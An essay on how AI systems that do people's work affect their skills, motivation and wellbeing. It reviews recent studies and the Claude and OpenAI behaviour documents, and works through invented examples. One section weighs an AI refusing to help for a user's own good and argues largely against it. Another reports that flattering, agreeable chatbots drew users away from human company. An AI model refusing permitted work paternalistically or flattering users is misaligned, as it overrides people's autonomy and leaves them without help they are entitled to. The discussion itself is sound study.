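Chess is the best test of whether people go on valuing a skill once machines surpass them at it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and the gap has since become enormous. Magnus Carlsen holds the record for the highest rating any human has reached, 2882, while lists that rank chess programs put the best ones above 3,600. The rating system gives a player's expected share of the points as:

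*expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))*

With a rating gap of about 720 points, the human would expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because the programs get their ratings by playing one another.

People have not given up chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, reported 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures count accounts, including those of people who no longer play, and the surge that began in 2020 owed much to lockdowns and a television series about a chess prodigy. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that a game becomes pointless once machines play it better. Karlan notes that grandmasters still compete for large prizes, that players have learned new openings from computers, and that faster forms of the game have become popular. He expects people in other fields to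 go on to harder things too, provided that machines teach well and people are not yet near the limit of what they can do.

Lee Sedol, by contrast, retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo by four games to one. He said that even if he became the best player through frantic effort, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for retiring. Karlan argues that Lee had lost little of value, because most of the value is in the games themselves, not in being ranked first. A fighter jet's greater speed takes nothing away from the fastest runner in the world. Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything, since playing was not difficult for it. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues instead that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account.

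Lee may have lost more than Karlan allows. On Keller's view, people's wellbeing depends partly on reaching the goals they have, and if Lee wanted to be the best player of any kind, a machine put that goal permanently out of his reach. Other players could be content with being the best human. Someone who wants to build a good boat can still do so even if a machine builds a better one.

Chess also shows how much choosing to do something the hard way can depend on other people. Anyone can look up the best move on a phone, so tournaments and chess websites ban players who use a computer during a game. Players have opponents who know how hard a win was, and clubs that have met for decades. The retired carpenter has none of this unless other people nearby also choose to keep building boats.

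Chess is a weaker guide to work. Nobody needed the result of a chess game, so a machine that played better left people's reasons for playing almost unchanged. Karlan's contrasting example is predicting how proteins fold, which took skill and ingenuity before the program AlphaFold learned to do it. Biologists could still do this by hand as a kind of game, but universities paid them because other scientists needed the answers, and Karlan expects universities to stop paying for a skill that nobody needs. He adds that mostly people who were already well off could then afford years of practice. Suits's utopians do not have this problem, because their machines supply everyone with a living.

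## What happens to people when AI does part of the work

Unlike a lottery prize or a guaranteed income, an AI system supplies the finished work, so someone who asks it for a short story has less reason to learn to write one.

AI help is also cheap and covers nearly every kind of task. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed a national survey of employed Americans from March 2026. Just over half had used AI in their work, most often to look for information, write messages and documents, or come up with ideas. More than a fifth had used it for at least five of the 11 kinds of task listed. People win a lottery prize once, but they can now choose between doing something themselves and having it done for them with every email and school essay. The machine's user could make up for not building a boat by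 learning something else, but he would have to turn down the same kind of help there too.

Finally, AI reaches everyone at about the same time, not one household at a time, and people who all have it may need each other less. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Salomon and colleagues of software students who worked in teams with unrestricted access to AI. The students asked AI before they asked their teammates, and so worked together less. A student who knows a lot about databases might once have been the person everyone went to for help, and he can lose that position even if he doesn't use AI himself.

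Experiments can hardly detect this kind of loss, because even when researchers withhold AI from one group, both groups live in a society where everyone else has it.

### The case against frictionless AI

In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) make the most direct case that AI can harm people by making things easy. They define friction as the difficulty people meet in pursuing a goal, often along with frustration and corrective feedback. They argue that a moderate amount helps people learn, keeps them motivated and makes their work meaningful. Too much overwhelms them, and with very little they miss these benefits, like someone who takes a chairlift up a mountain.

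They also worry that as AI replaces effort in some area of life, people lose motivation in that area and so depend on AI more, which erodes their motivation further.

Zohar and her colleagues argue that washing machines and spellcheckers, which few people want to give up, remove tedious obstacles that taught people little, while AI also removes useful friction. With AI, a person can go from a rough idea to judging a finished draft without doing any of the work in between. The researchers add that no other technology in their lifetime has targeted creative work so directly. This seems right about essay writing, though before they were born, recorded music had already replaced much of the playing and singing at home.

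Their argument about relationships is similar. Loneliness is painful, but like hunger it motivates people to relieve it, for example by calling a friend or accepting an invitation. An AI companion may ease loneliness enough to remove that motivation. It also tends to agree with its user, whereas friends disagree, need things at inconvenient times and point out mistakes.

Only some of these claims rest on data about people using AI, as the table shows.

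| Claim | Evidence that Zohar and colleagues cite | Data on people using AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Struggle helps people learn | Older research on learning, and an experiment on writing essays with ChatGPT | Yes, the essay experiment |
| Effort makes work more meaningful | Experiments that made pointless tasks harder, and a comparison of people's own prose with prose ChatGPT helped them write | Yes, the comparison of prose |
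| Easy results weaken the will to work | Research from 1992 on rewarding effort | No |
| Dependence on AI feeds on itself | Reasoning from the claims above | No |
| Loneliness pushes people towards others | Research on loneliness in general | No |
| AI can comfort people | A study in which people rated AI's sympathetic replies above human ones, but lower once they knew the source | Yes |
| AI companions crowd out friends | Tests showing that AI systems trained to be warm agree with users more | No, only on the systems |

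In the prose comparison, people found their own writing more meaningful than the AI-assisted version, and they wanted as much money for their own mediocre text as for the more polished one. Similarly, the students valued their crumpled paper cranes almost as highly as strangers valued expert ones.

Newer studies have tested parts of the case. Most measure skill or motivation, which may affect wellbeing later, rather than wellbeing itself. Nearly all cover periods of a few minutes to one semester.

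### Solving problems after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Two used fractions and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college admissions test. Some participants worked through a set of problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and the others worked without AI. The researchers gave the assistant the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?".

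The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem and lost no money for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
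|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7%* |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*Difference not statistically significant.

The first version exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with an AI assistant could solve that many without knowing any arithmetic. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. In the improved version, everyone took a short test before anyone had access to AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

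Participants in the improved version also said how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers, 61% of the AI group, later solved 65% of the problems alone and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI. This doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the people without AI, although both groups had done the same work unaided. The people who ignored the assistant were therefore probably better at fractions or more motivated, and those who asked for answers may have been worse or less motivated to begin with.

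Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that after getting answers in seconds, they find two minutes on a fraction problem long. The researchers compare this to hedonic adaptation. If the comparison is right, some days of unaided work might shift people's expectations back, but the experiments couldn't test this because they ended minutes after participants lost the assistant. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

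Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in a supervised room, some with AI and some without. They then took two tests without AI, one immediately and one a week later. Students who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though their advantage was smaller on the second. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed the learning more.

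The advantage lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from high school mathematics, where Bastani and colleagues found that practising with an AI model left students worse at solving problems alone, but a version designed to guide them reduced the harm.

The two main studies differ in what the AI replaced. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people practised by working out the answers, so those who got the answers from the assistant missed that practice. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students learned largely by reading, and AI gave them more time to read. The boat builder could likewise spend longer learning to fit planks if a machine sanded them for her, but not if the machine did the fitting.

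### Feeling less accomplished

In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students who were taking a first programming course and could use AI for some of the work. Eight said they felt less accomplished after using it. Those who had it write code described a more persistent loss than those who used it for explanations or to find mistakes. One student said that her team felt less accomplished if they just used AI, but "the same amount of accomplishment" if they used it a little. Another felt somewhat less accomplished even with limited use, which he put down to being stubborn.

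Three students said AI made some of their programming more enjoyable or less tedious. One of them, a beginner, also said she felt less accomplished after using AI and would probably fail the course without it. AI can therefore increase a person's enjoyment while reducing their sense of accomplishment, and this student would have counted as better off in a survey that measured only enjoyment.

Just knowing about AI discouraged some students. One who found coding exciting said it was "kind of demoralizing" that AI could do in three seconds what took her so long. Nearly all the students said they preferred to learn through their own effort, but nearly all felt tempted to use AI as a shortcut. People in Suits's utopia face the same difficulty, because they have to keep choosing the hard way. Some students kept choosing it by setting themselves limits, while others used AI in ways that conflicted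 with their own values.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The students volunteered in return for a little extra credit. Before asking about motivation, the interviewer also showed them a one-minute video of AI writing code, which may have made them gloomier.

Cassee and colleagues followed 43 software students for a semester as they designed and built a web application in teams. Some relied on AI so heavily that they ended up with a program they couldn't understand, then needed AI even more to change it. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and disconnected from their work. Others kept control, or regained it by making AI work in small steps they could test, asking it to explain its code, and editing its plans before it wrote anything. Looser deadlines and a class on working with AI seemed to help.

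Cassee and colleagues explain the disconnection with self-determination theory. In their account, deadlines that students couldn't control reduced their autonomy, and working beside a system that seemed more knowledgeable than they were reduced their sense of competence. But the study had no comparison group, and students who get stuck in a large project without AI probably feel frustrated and ashamed too.

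Results from student surveys and classroom trials are more mixed. According to *Validating the AIM–N*, students who used AI more often for their studies were more likely to feel that their tasks were pointless and to work only because of deadlines or pressure. They valued learning about as much as other students did. Their AI use could have caused these attitudes or resulted from them, since students who think a task is busywork have a good reason to hand it over. But *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes several studies in which AI raised motivation. In one, Iranian students learning English with help from ChatGPT became more motivated and wrote more accurately than a control group. In another, Chinese university students used AI language-learning tools for eight weeks and felt more in control and less anxious.

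### Creative work made with AI

The strongest evidence that people feel differently about work they made with AI comes from *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026), which reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain who used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled two creative works, one made alone and one made with AI, and rated how making them had felt. Most chose a piece of writing or a design, and most had not earned money from it.

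The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the first two experiments. Authenticity means how much people felt like themselves while making the work.

| | US, alone | US, with AI | UK, alone | UK, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 | 4.08 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Positive feelings | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Guilt | 1.48 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 1.84 |

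Of these, only the feelings measure wellbeing, and they describe how people remembered a single project. People also rated their AI-assisted work as less creative. But they still enjoyed making it, since 4 on the scale for feelings means "moderately", and they felt little guilt. The comparison is relevant only to the weak form of the claim, not the strong form, because nobody compared people who made something with AI to people who made nothing.

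People may value their own work more because they put more effort into it, as the students did with their IKEA boxes. Carson and colleagues think love matters more. Earlier research had found that buyers prefer handmade goods partly because they believe the goods contain the maker's love, and Carson and colleagues asked whether makers see their own work the same way. In the British experiment, people rated how much of their love each work contained, how much effort it had taken, and how good, unusual and valuable it was. Ratings of love differed most, at 5.60 for work made alone and 3.92 for work made with AI.

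The researchers then checked whether people who saw a larger gap in love between their two works also saw a larger gap in authenticity. When all five explanations were considered together, about 0.51 points of the 1.25-point authenticity gap was associated with love, 0.16 with effort and 0.05 with quality, while about 0.50 remained unexplained. In the third experiment, with 200 Americans, love again accounted for about half of the gap, and effort's contribution was too small to distinguish from zero. In the British data, the gaps in authenticity and positive feelings remained after adjusting for effort.

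The gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared once Carson and colleagues adjusted for effort, so an easy project made without AI might have been just as unmotivating.

The evidence that love causes authenticity is also weaker than it looks. People rated both in the same sitting, and someone who thinks a poem expresses who they are will probably also say that it contains their love, so the two ratings may reflect a single feeling. To test whether love is the cause, the third experiment asked some people to dwell on the parts of their own work they had felt passionate about, and others on the parts they hadn't. Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly. The researchers suspect that love for one's own work is hard to change, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that love causes authenticity.

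Carson and colleagues also did not decide who used AI for what. People may write a wedding poem themselves and ask AI to help with a poster for a jumble sale, but they would have cared less about the poster even without AI. In the British experiment, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or home-made item as the work they had made alone, while only 25 chose one as the work they had made with AI. The researchers left the use of AI up to participants because they doubted that a laboratory task would arouse real love or pride. This makes the evidence about cause less certain, but it let them study works that people cared about.

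Carson and colleagues cite two other studies. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people who had used AI for creative work later lost more intrinsic motivation and became more bored than people who had relied on their own effort. Hass and colleagues (2026) found that people felt guiltier when AI wrote their emotionally meaningful messages than when they wrote the messages themselves, because passing off the words as their own felt dishonest.

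### Time saved at work

Paid work includes many tasks that people would be glad to lose. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Around half had saved almost nothing, and a few had saved more than 20%.

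People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work. Like the German cash recipients, these workers got something extra and kept their jobs.

The workers also rated how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings were 0.039 points higher for each 1% of working time saved. At that rate, the average saving corresponds to a rating about 0.15 points higher, and a saving of 20% to one about 0.8 points higher. The relationship held after Suh and Oh adjusted for changes in output, so people seemed to like the saved time itself. These results rely on workers' own estimates, and someone who likes AI may overestimate both the time saved and the change in satisfaction.

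Suh and Oh also asked which tasks gave people fulfilment or a sense of achievement. The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others, whereas it should have risen in all of them if AI took over only drudgery. Relatively few workers reported a clear improvement in both their time and their tasks.

Software developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) similarly agreed that AI helped with monotonous tasks (4.50 on a scale from 1 to 5) and made work less strenuous (4.05), but they were almost neutral about whether it made them feel more fulfilled (2.91).

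Whether a task is drudgery depends on who is doing it. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) compares some workers to sculptors, who like to shape the material themselves, and others to miners, who like to search through it for something valuable. An AI system that produces ten drafts takes away the sculptor's favourite part of the job but gives the miner more to search through. Giving both workers the same system could therefore improve one job and make the other worse.

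### Life satisfaction and loneliness

The best evidence on AI and life satisfaction comes from a survey of 6,238 employed adults, analysed by Bather and colleagues. They counted how many of 11 kinds of task each person had used AI for, and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, income, region, occupation and working from home. People who had used AI for roughly three more kinds of task (1 SD) were 0.11 SD more satisfied with their lives, or about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were no more likely to be seriously distressed.

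However, they were 13% more likely to say they felt lonely at least sometimes. About 26% of all the workers felt this way, so the difference is about three or four more lonely people in every hundred. It appeared only after the researchers adjusted for income and education, because heavy users of AI tend to be well paid and well-paid people are less lonely.

Bather and colleagues suggest that AI makes people more satisfied by saving them time, but that people also stop asking colleagues quick questions and lose the chat that came with them. That fits what happened in the student teams, but it is still a guess because the survey did not measure time saved or conversations at work. Working from home does not seem to explain the link between AI use and loneliness, which became slightly stronger after they adjusted for it.

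The survey took place once, so it can't show what came first. Lonely people may withdraw from their colleagues and ask AI instead. The extra satisfaction may come from the job, because people with varied and interesting work have more kinds of task to use AI for. The occupational groups were too broad to rule this out, since one combined managers with lawyers. *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*, which reports a survey of 1,800 adults in Hong Kong, notes that earlier studies of the subject had mixed results. Bather and colleagues did not examine purpose in life.

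The evidence on AI companions is less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on people who chat with AI characters on Character.AI and answered the same questions at two points in time. Sustained companionship with these characters predicted lower wellbeing, and reduced contact with other people accounted for the link. But three of the six questions in the wellbeing score were about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who saw less of others would score lower almost by definition. A score based on life satisfaction and feelings alone would be a fairer test.

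*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few trials have compared people who use chatbots with people who don't, which is a large gap in the evidence. Trials usually compare different kinds of chatbot. In a three-week trial of this kind, people whose chatbots flattered and agreed with them more became less satisfied with meeting others in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot. This supports Zohar and colleagues' worry that agreeable companions make human company seem worse by comparison. It also suggests that the harm depends on how the chatbot behaves, which its makers can change.

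### Doing what was out of reach before

Some people would have no company without AI. Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to people such as an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, or someone whose disability keeps them at home. They cite no data on this, but the reasoning is sound, because loneliness does little good by pushing people to seek company when there is nobody to find.

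AI can also help people do work they couldn't do without it. Cassee and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which ten advanced students had three hours to change a large program they had never seen, half of them with ChatGPT. Among students with only a moderate grasp of the program, those with AI completed a task that those without it did not, but using AI didn't improve their understanding of the program.

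Zohar and colleagues think the balance of AI's benefits and harms depends on a person's stage of life. People who have already learned to persevere can use AI to save time, while young people risk missing the experiences that would have taught them to. This is plausible for skills, but it leaves out people like the retired carpenter, who has long had the skills and would still lose the experience of building.

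In the Korean survey, workers with less experience saved more time with AI, by nearly 2 percentage points for a 20-year difference in experience. Beginners therefore face a conflict, because the people who save the most time with AI today are often those with the most left to learn from doing the work themselves.

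## What an AI system that serves people's goals should do

A woman asks an AI system to write her speech for her sister's wedding, and a minute later she has one that is better than anything she could have written. If she only wanted the guests to hear a good speech, the system has given her what she wanted. But if she wanted to find the words for her sister herself, the system has failed her by treating a process goal as an outcome goal, and nobody could tell that from reading the speech.

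Teaching someone who only wanted the result is an easier mistake to correct. If a man with a deadline asks for a completed tax return and gets a lesson on allowable expenses, he will be annoyed, but he can say so and have the return a minute later. The woman who wanted to write her own speech can't forget a good one she has already read. Tankelevitch and colleagues report that AI can fix people's attention on particular ideas when it comes into creative work too early, so anything she writes now may be a variation on the AI's jokes.

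### When to hand over a whole task

A rough sum shows when a person gains by having a machine do a task from start to finish, compared with doing it alone:

*gain from handing over = quality gained + (hours freed × value of an hour) − value of doing it oneself*

The last term covers what people get from the work besides its result, such as enjoyment, practice, or the feeling of having done something for a sister. The numbers in the table are invented, and one point is the value of an ordinary free hour to the person.

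| Task | Quality gained | Hours freed × value of an hour | Value of doing it oneself | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | 1 | 5 × 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Wedding speech | 2 | 4 × 1 | 9 | −3 |

The machine improves the speech more than the tax return, but the woman is still worse off if she hands the speech over. A better machine wouldn't change this unless it raised the speech's quality by more than 5 points.

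The value of a freed hour depends on how the person uses it. Handing over the tax return gains the man 1 point before counting the five hours it frees. If he spends them at the swimming pool with his daughter, and each is worth 3 points to him, he gains 16 points in total. If he spends them scrolling on his phone, at 0.2 points an hour, he gains 2. If he lies awake worrying about money, at −0.5 an hour, he loses 1.5, even though he got a better return and avoided a task he dislikes. Handing over the speech can also be worthwhile. If the woman has a newborn baby and uses the time for four hours of sleep worth 2 points each, she gains 1 point overall and is right to hand it over.

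The system controls the quality of the return but not what the man does with his evening. It could suggest the swimming pool, which he might appreciate or find intrusive. The students who had to wait with nothing to do didn't welcome the free time, but the Korean workers who saved time with AI seemed to like it.

The test is deliberately simple. It counts one task at a time, so it can miss a loss that builds up. Suppose a student gains 1 point from each of 30 programming exercises he hands over, then loses 60 points at the end of the course because he can't write a program. He lost 2 points on each exercise without seeing it at the time. The test also ignores other people, including the bride, who may care who wrote the speech. And it uses the value the person places on doing the task, which suits a desire theorist. An objective list theorist who counts achievement as a good would add something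 for the speech-writer's achievement even if she placed no value on it.

### Four ways to answer a request

A system that could meet any request outright has at least four options. It can do what the person asks, ask which kind of goal they have, help without finishing the task, or refuse to help for the person's own good.

Suppose two people ask an AI system for a speech for the same wedding. One is the bride's sister. The other is a colleague of the groom whom the family asked to speak at the last minute, and who places no value on writing the speech himself. The system might help the sister without finishing the speech for her by asking which childhood memories she wants to include and then commenting on her draft. Suppose this adds 1 point of quality and saves her an hour, but takes away 1 of the 9 points she gets from writing the speech. Suppose also that being asked what kind of help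 they want is a nuisance that takes away half a point. Once the system has the answer, it writes the colleague's speech and helps the sister with hers.

| What the system does | Gain for the colleague | Gain for the sister |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the speech | 6 | −3 |
| Asks first | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps without finishing | 2 | 1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want to do the work. If *p* is the chance that the request comes from someone like the sister, writing the speech gives an average gain of 6 − 9*p*, and asking first gives 5.5 − 5*p*. With these numbers, asking is better than writing the speech once *p* is above one in eight. If *p* is above seven in eight, the system should skip the question and help the person write it. Hardly anyone wants to fill in their own tax return, so asking everyone about that would waste their time, but the system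 should ask before writing a wedding speech.

The answer may not be reliable, though. People don't always know which kind of goal they have, and "Would you rather write this yourself?" can sound like a reproach. It might be better to ask the woman what she most wants her sister to hear. If she has a lot to say, she probably wants to write the speech herself, and she can use her answer to start it.

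A system that remembers earlier conversations can ask less often what kind of help a person wants. Someone who said in spring that she was learning Spanish may want corrections to her own sentences instead of a translation. But if her landlord in Madrid sends a letter about a gas leak, she wants a translation. A system that applied her earlier remark to every request would withhold the translation, which is the opposite of the mistake it made with the wedding speech.

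### Refusing for someone's own good

In the table, refusing never beats helping without finishing the task, because refusing leaves both people where they would have been without the AI. The argument for refusing is that people who get partial help may go on to ask the AI to do the whole task. Someone who asks for comments on her draft at nine in the evening may ask for the whole speech by eleven.

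This would be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's benefit. Self-determination theory gives the most support to the worry about effortless provision, but it also treats autonomy as a need alongside competence. A system that refused the carpenter a boat to protect his skill would therefore damage his autonomy to serve his competence.

Many people also need the result. A carer writing to an insurance company needs a letter that will get her mother's operation approved, and gains little from learning to write one. A man with severe dyslexia may have struggled with letters all his life. A system often can't tell from a request whether it comes from someone like them or from someone avoiding useful practice. If it refuses everyone, it will do the most harm to those with the greatest need, and the others can usually use a different system.

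The evidence isn't strong enough to justify overriding people either. The studies that found harm from AI help were short and mostly measured skill, so they give a system little basis for deciding that someone would live better without help on a particular speech.

Refusing is much easier to defend when the person has asked for it in advance. A student might tell the system in September to give her only hints with her mathematics until the exam, whatever she says later. If it withholds a full answer in November, it is following her instruction, though she may not see it that way the night before a deadline. She would still need a way to cancel the arrangement, or an instruction from two months ago would count for more than anything she has learned since.

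### Choosing ease now and regretting it later

An AI system that does whatever people ask can also work against their goals. Economists describe many people as present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive today. They may choose an easy option that they didn't want last week and will regret next month.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a practice essay takes a student 5 points of effort on the day she writes it and brings her 8 points of benefit a month later. She counts any future effort or benefit at half its value.

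- A week before, both the cost and the benefit are in the future. The essay is worth 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 1.5 to her, so she plans to write it.
- On the day, the effort counts in full and the benefit counts half. The essay is worth 0.5 × 8 − 5 = −1, so she asks a machine to write it.
- A month later, she thinks that the essay would have been worth 8 − 5 = 3, and wishes she had done it.

If a system simply does what she asks, it follows her judgement from the one day out of three when she wanted the easy option. The engineering students Tran and colleagues interviewed felt a similar temptation.

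The student's earlier plan may still be wrong. If she has caught flu since last week, she has a good reason to change her mind. People also regret the hours they spent doing something the hard way. The system can avoid choosing between her earlier and later preferences by asking her a week ahead, while she is planning, how much help she wants on the day.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

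Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants them to behave. The document lists what Claude should pay attention to in a request: the person's immediate desire, the final goal behind it, any unstated standards, the person's autonomy, and their wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want Claude to rewrite its content.

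Their rule on reliance is close to the distinction between outcome and process goals. Relying on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

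Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, but say Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They call paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and say that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe. Claude should avoid flattery and be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is.

So under Anthropic's rules Claude should complete the tax return, and should give the student hints if she has said she wants to learn. The wedding speech is harder because the bride's sister hasn't mentioned improving her writing, asking for one speech is hardly dependence, and Claude doesn't know whether she would endorse the request on reflection. Under the rules, Claude should ask a question only when the request itself is ambiguous, and "write me a speech" seems clear, so Claude could follow them and still make the mistake.

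Companies that build products on Claude can also restrict its default behavior. A language school, for example, could have it correct students' sentences but not translate whole texts. Adults who sign up for a language course have chosen to be taught, so this restriction is less paternalistic than it sounds.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. In the April 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), the company called its assistant "fundamentally a tool" and aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise it. The newest version came out on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is reorganised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's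 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also adds defaults for supporting human agency.

A person can keep her autonomy in this sense while losing agency. Someone who can have any speech, boat or song on request has a great deal of choice, but if she gradually stops being able to write or build anything, she is less able to act for herself. That would not have counted as a loss under the 2025 aim of maximising autonomy, but it does under the new wording.

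Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the main passages of the new text on weighing what people ask for now against what they might want later. A model that only follows instructions literally, or aims for immediate approval, is of little use in cases people didn't foresee. But one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. In its example, a user might later regret an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made.

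This rules out refusing for someone's own good and, in at least some cases, simply complying. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, approves of much of the document but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email may be one of these, since nearly everyone agrees that a friend should say "sleep on it". It is less clear whether a friend should say anything to a tired woman who wants a speech by Saturday.

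Commercial pressure could work against this, since a company that earns more when people use its system more has a reason to want them to depend on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company aims to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders would need data on how the models behave to judge whether it succeeds. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models can fall short of the documents that describe how they should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and the web page of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* carries a similar warning about Claude.

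### Designs that keep people involved

Researchers have begun to build systems that help people without finishing the task for them. Tankelevitch and colleagues, who summarised a 2025 workshop on the subject, describe the shared approach as helping people deal with difficulties as they arise, so that they can solve the problem themselves. People helped this way reason forwards to a solution, whereas people who start with a finished answer have to reason backwards to check it, and may not bother.

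Ayyappan and Joyner let students switch between two modes, "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question", so they could choose the one that suited their goal for each problem. Gmeiner and colleagues tested agents that asked designers reflective questions and helped them plan while they worked with AI. They found that this could help designers work out what they wanted and judge the results. Khurana and Chilana concluded that a system should automate the routine steps and guide people through the complicated decisions if they are new to the task, want to learn, or are doing something creative.

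These are mostly prototypes and small studies. The most informative test is Bastani and colleagues' experiment, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, others with a tutor version that had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and a third group with only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

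| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The users of the tutor version had done more than twice as well in practice as the students with books, but they did no better in the exam. They also overestimated how well they had done in it. This is a problem for any system that relies on asking people whether its help is doing them good.

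Offering people a choice of modes may not be enough either. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, most people who had an AI assistant used it for answers, not hints. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which students used AI to fix faulty code. Students who understood the problem asked specific questions and did better, while the others asked vague questions, relied on the AI too much and followed it down unproductive paths. A design that relies on people asking for the right kind of help will therefore do least for those who most need to learn.

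At work, the difficulty is getting people to accept such a system. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask how a system can show that the extra thinking is worth the time when people are trying to finish a report. They also question whether thinking has to be difficult to be valuable. If it doesn't, designers who add difficulty for its own sake make people's work worse without any benefit. The tests so far have mostly measured learning and the quality of people's thinking, so nobody knows whether these designs make people more satisfied with their lives than a system that simply does the work.

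### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considered a more extreme version of the problem in "Fun Theory", a series of blog posts from 2008 and 2009. He asked what a future would have to be like for people to enjoy living in it if far more intelligent machines could do everything for them.

Yudkowsky's post "High Challenge" starts from the old prediction that machines will do all the work and people will spend their time playing games. He points out that games are full of tasks that take effort, and that people pay for them. Making a game easier doesn't always make it better, and he thinks the same is true of a life. He recommends clearing away low-quality drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than getting rid of work altogether. Applied to the test, this means handing over the tax return and spending the five hours on something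 like the speech.

"Living By Your Own Strength" notes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and played their own music, while people imagining the future tend to fill it with buttons that do things for its inhabitants. The essay instead asks what interesting things people could do for themselves, using their own minds and bodies or tools they understand.

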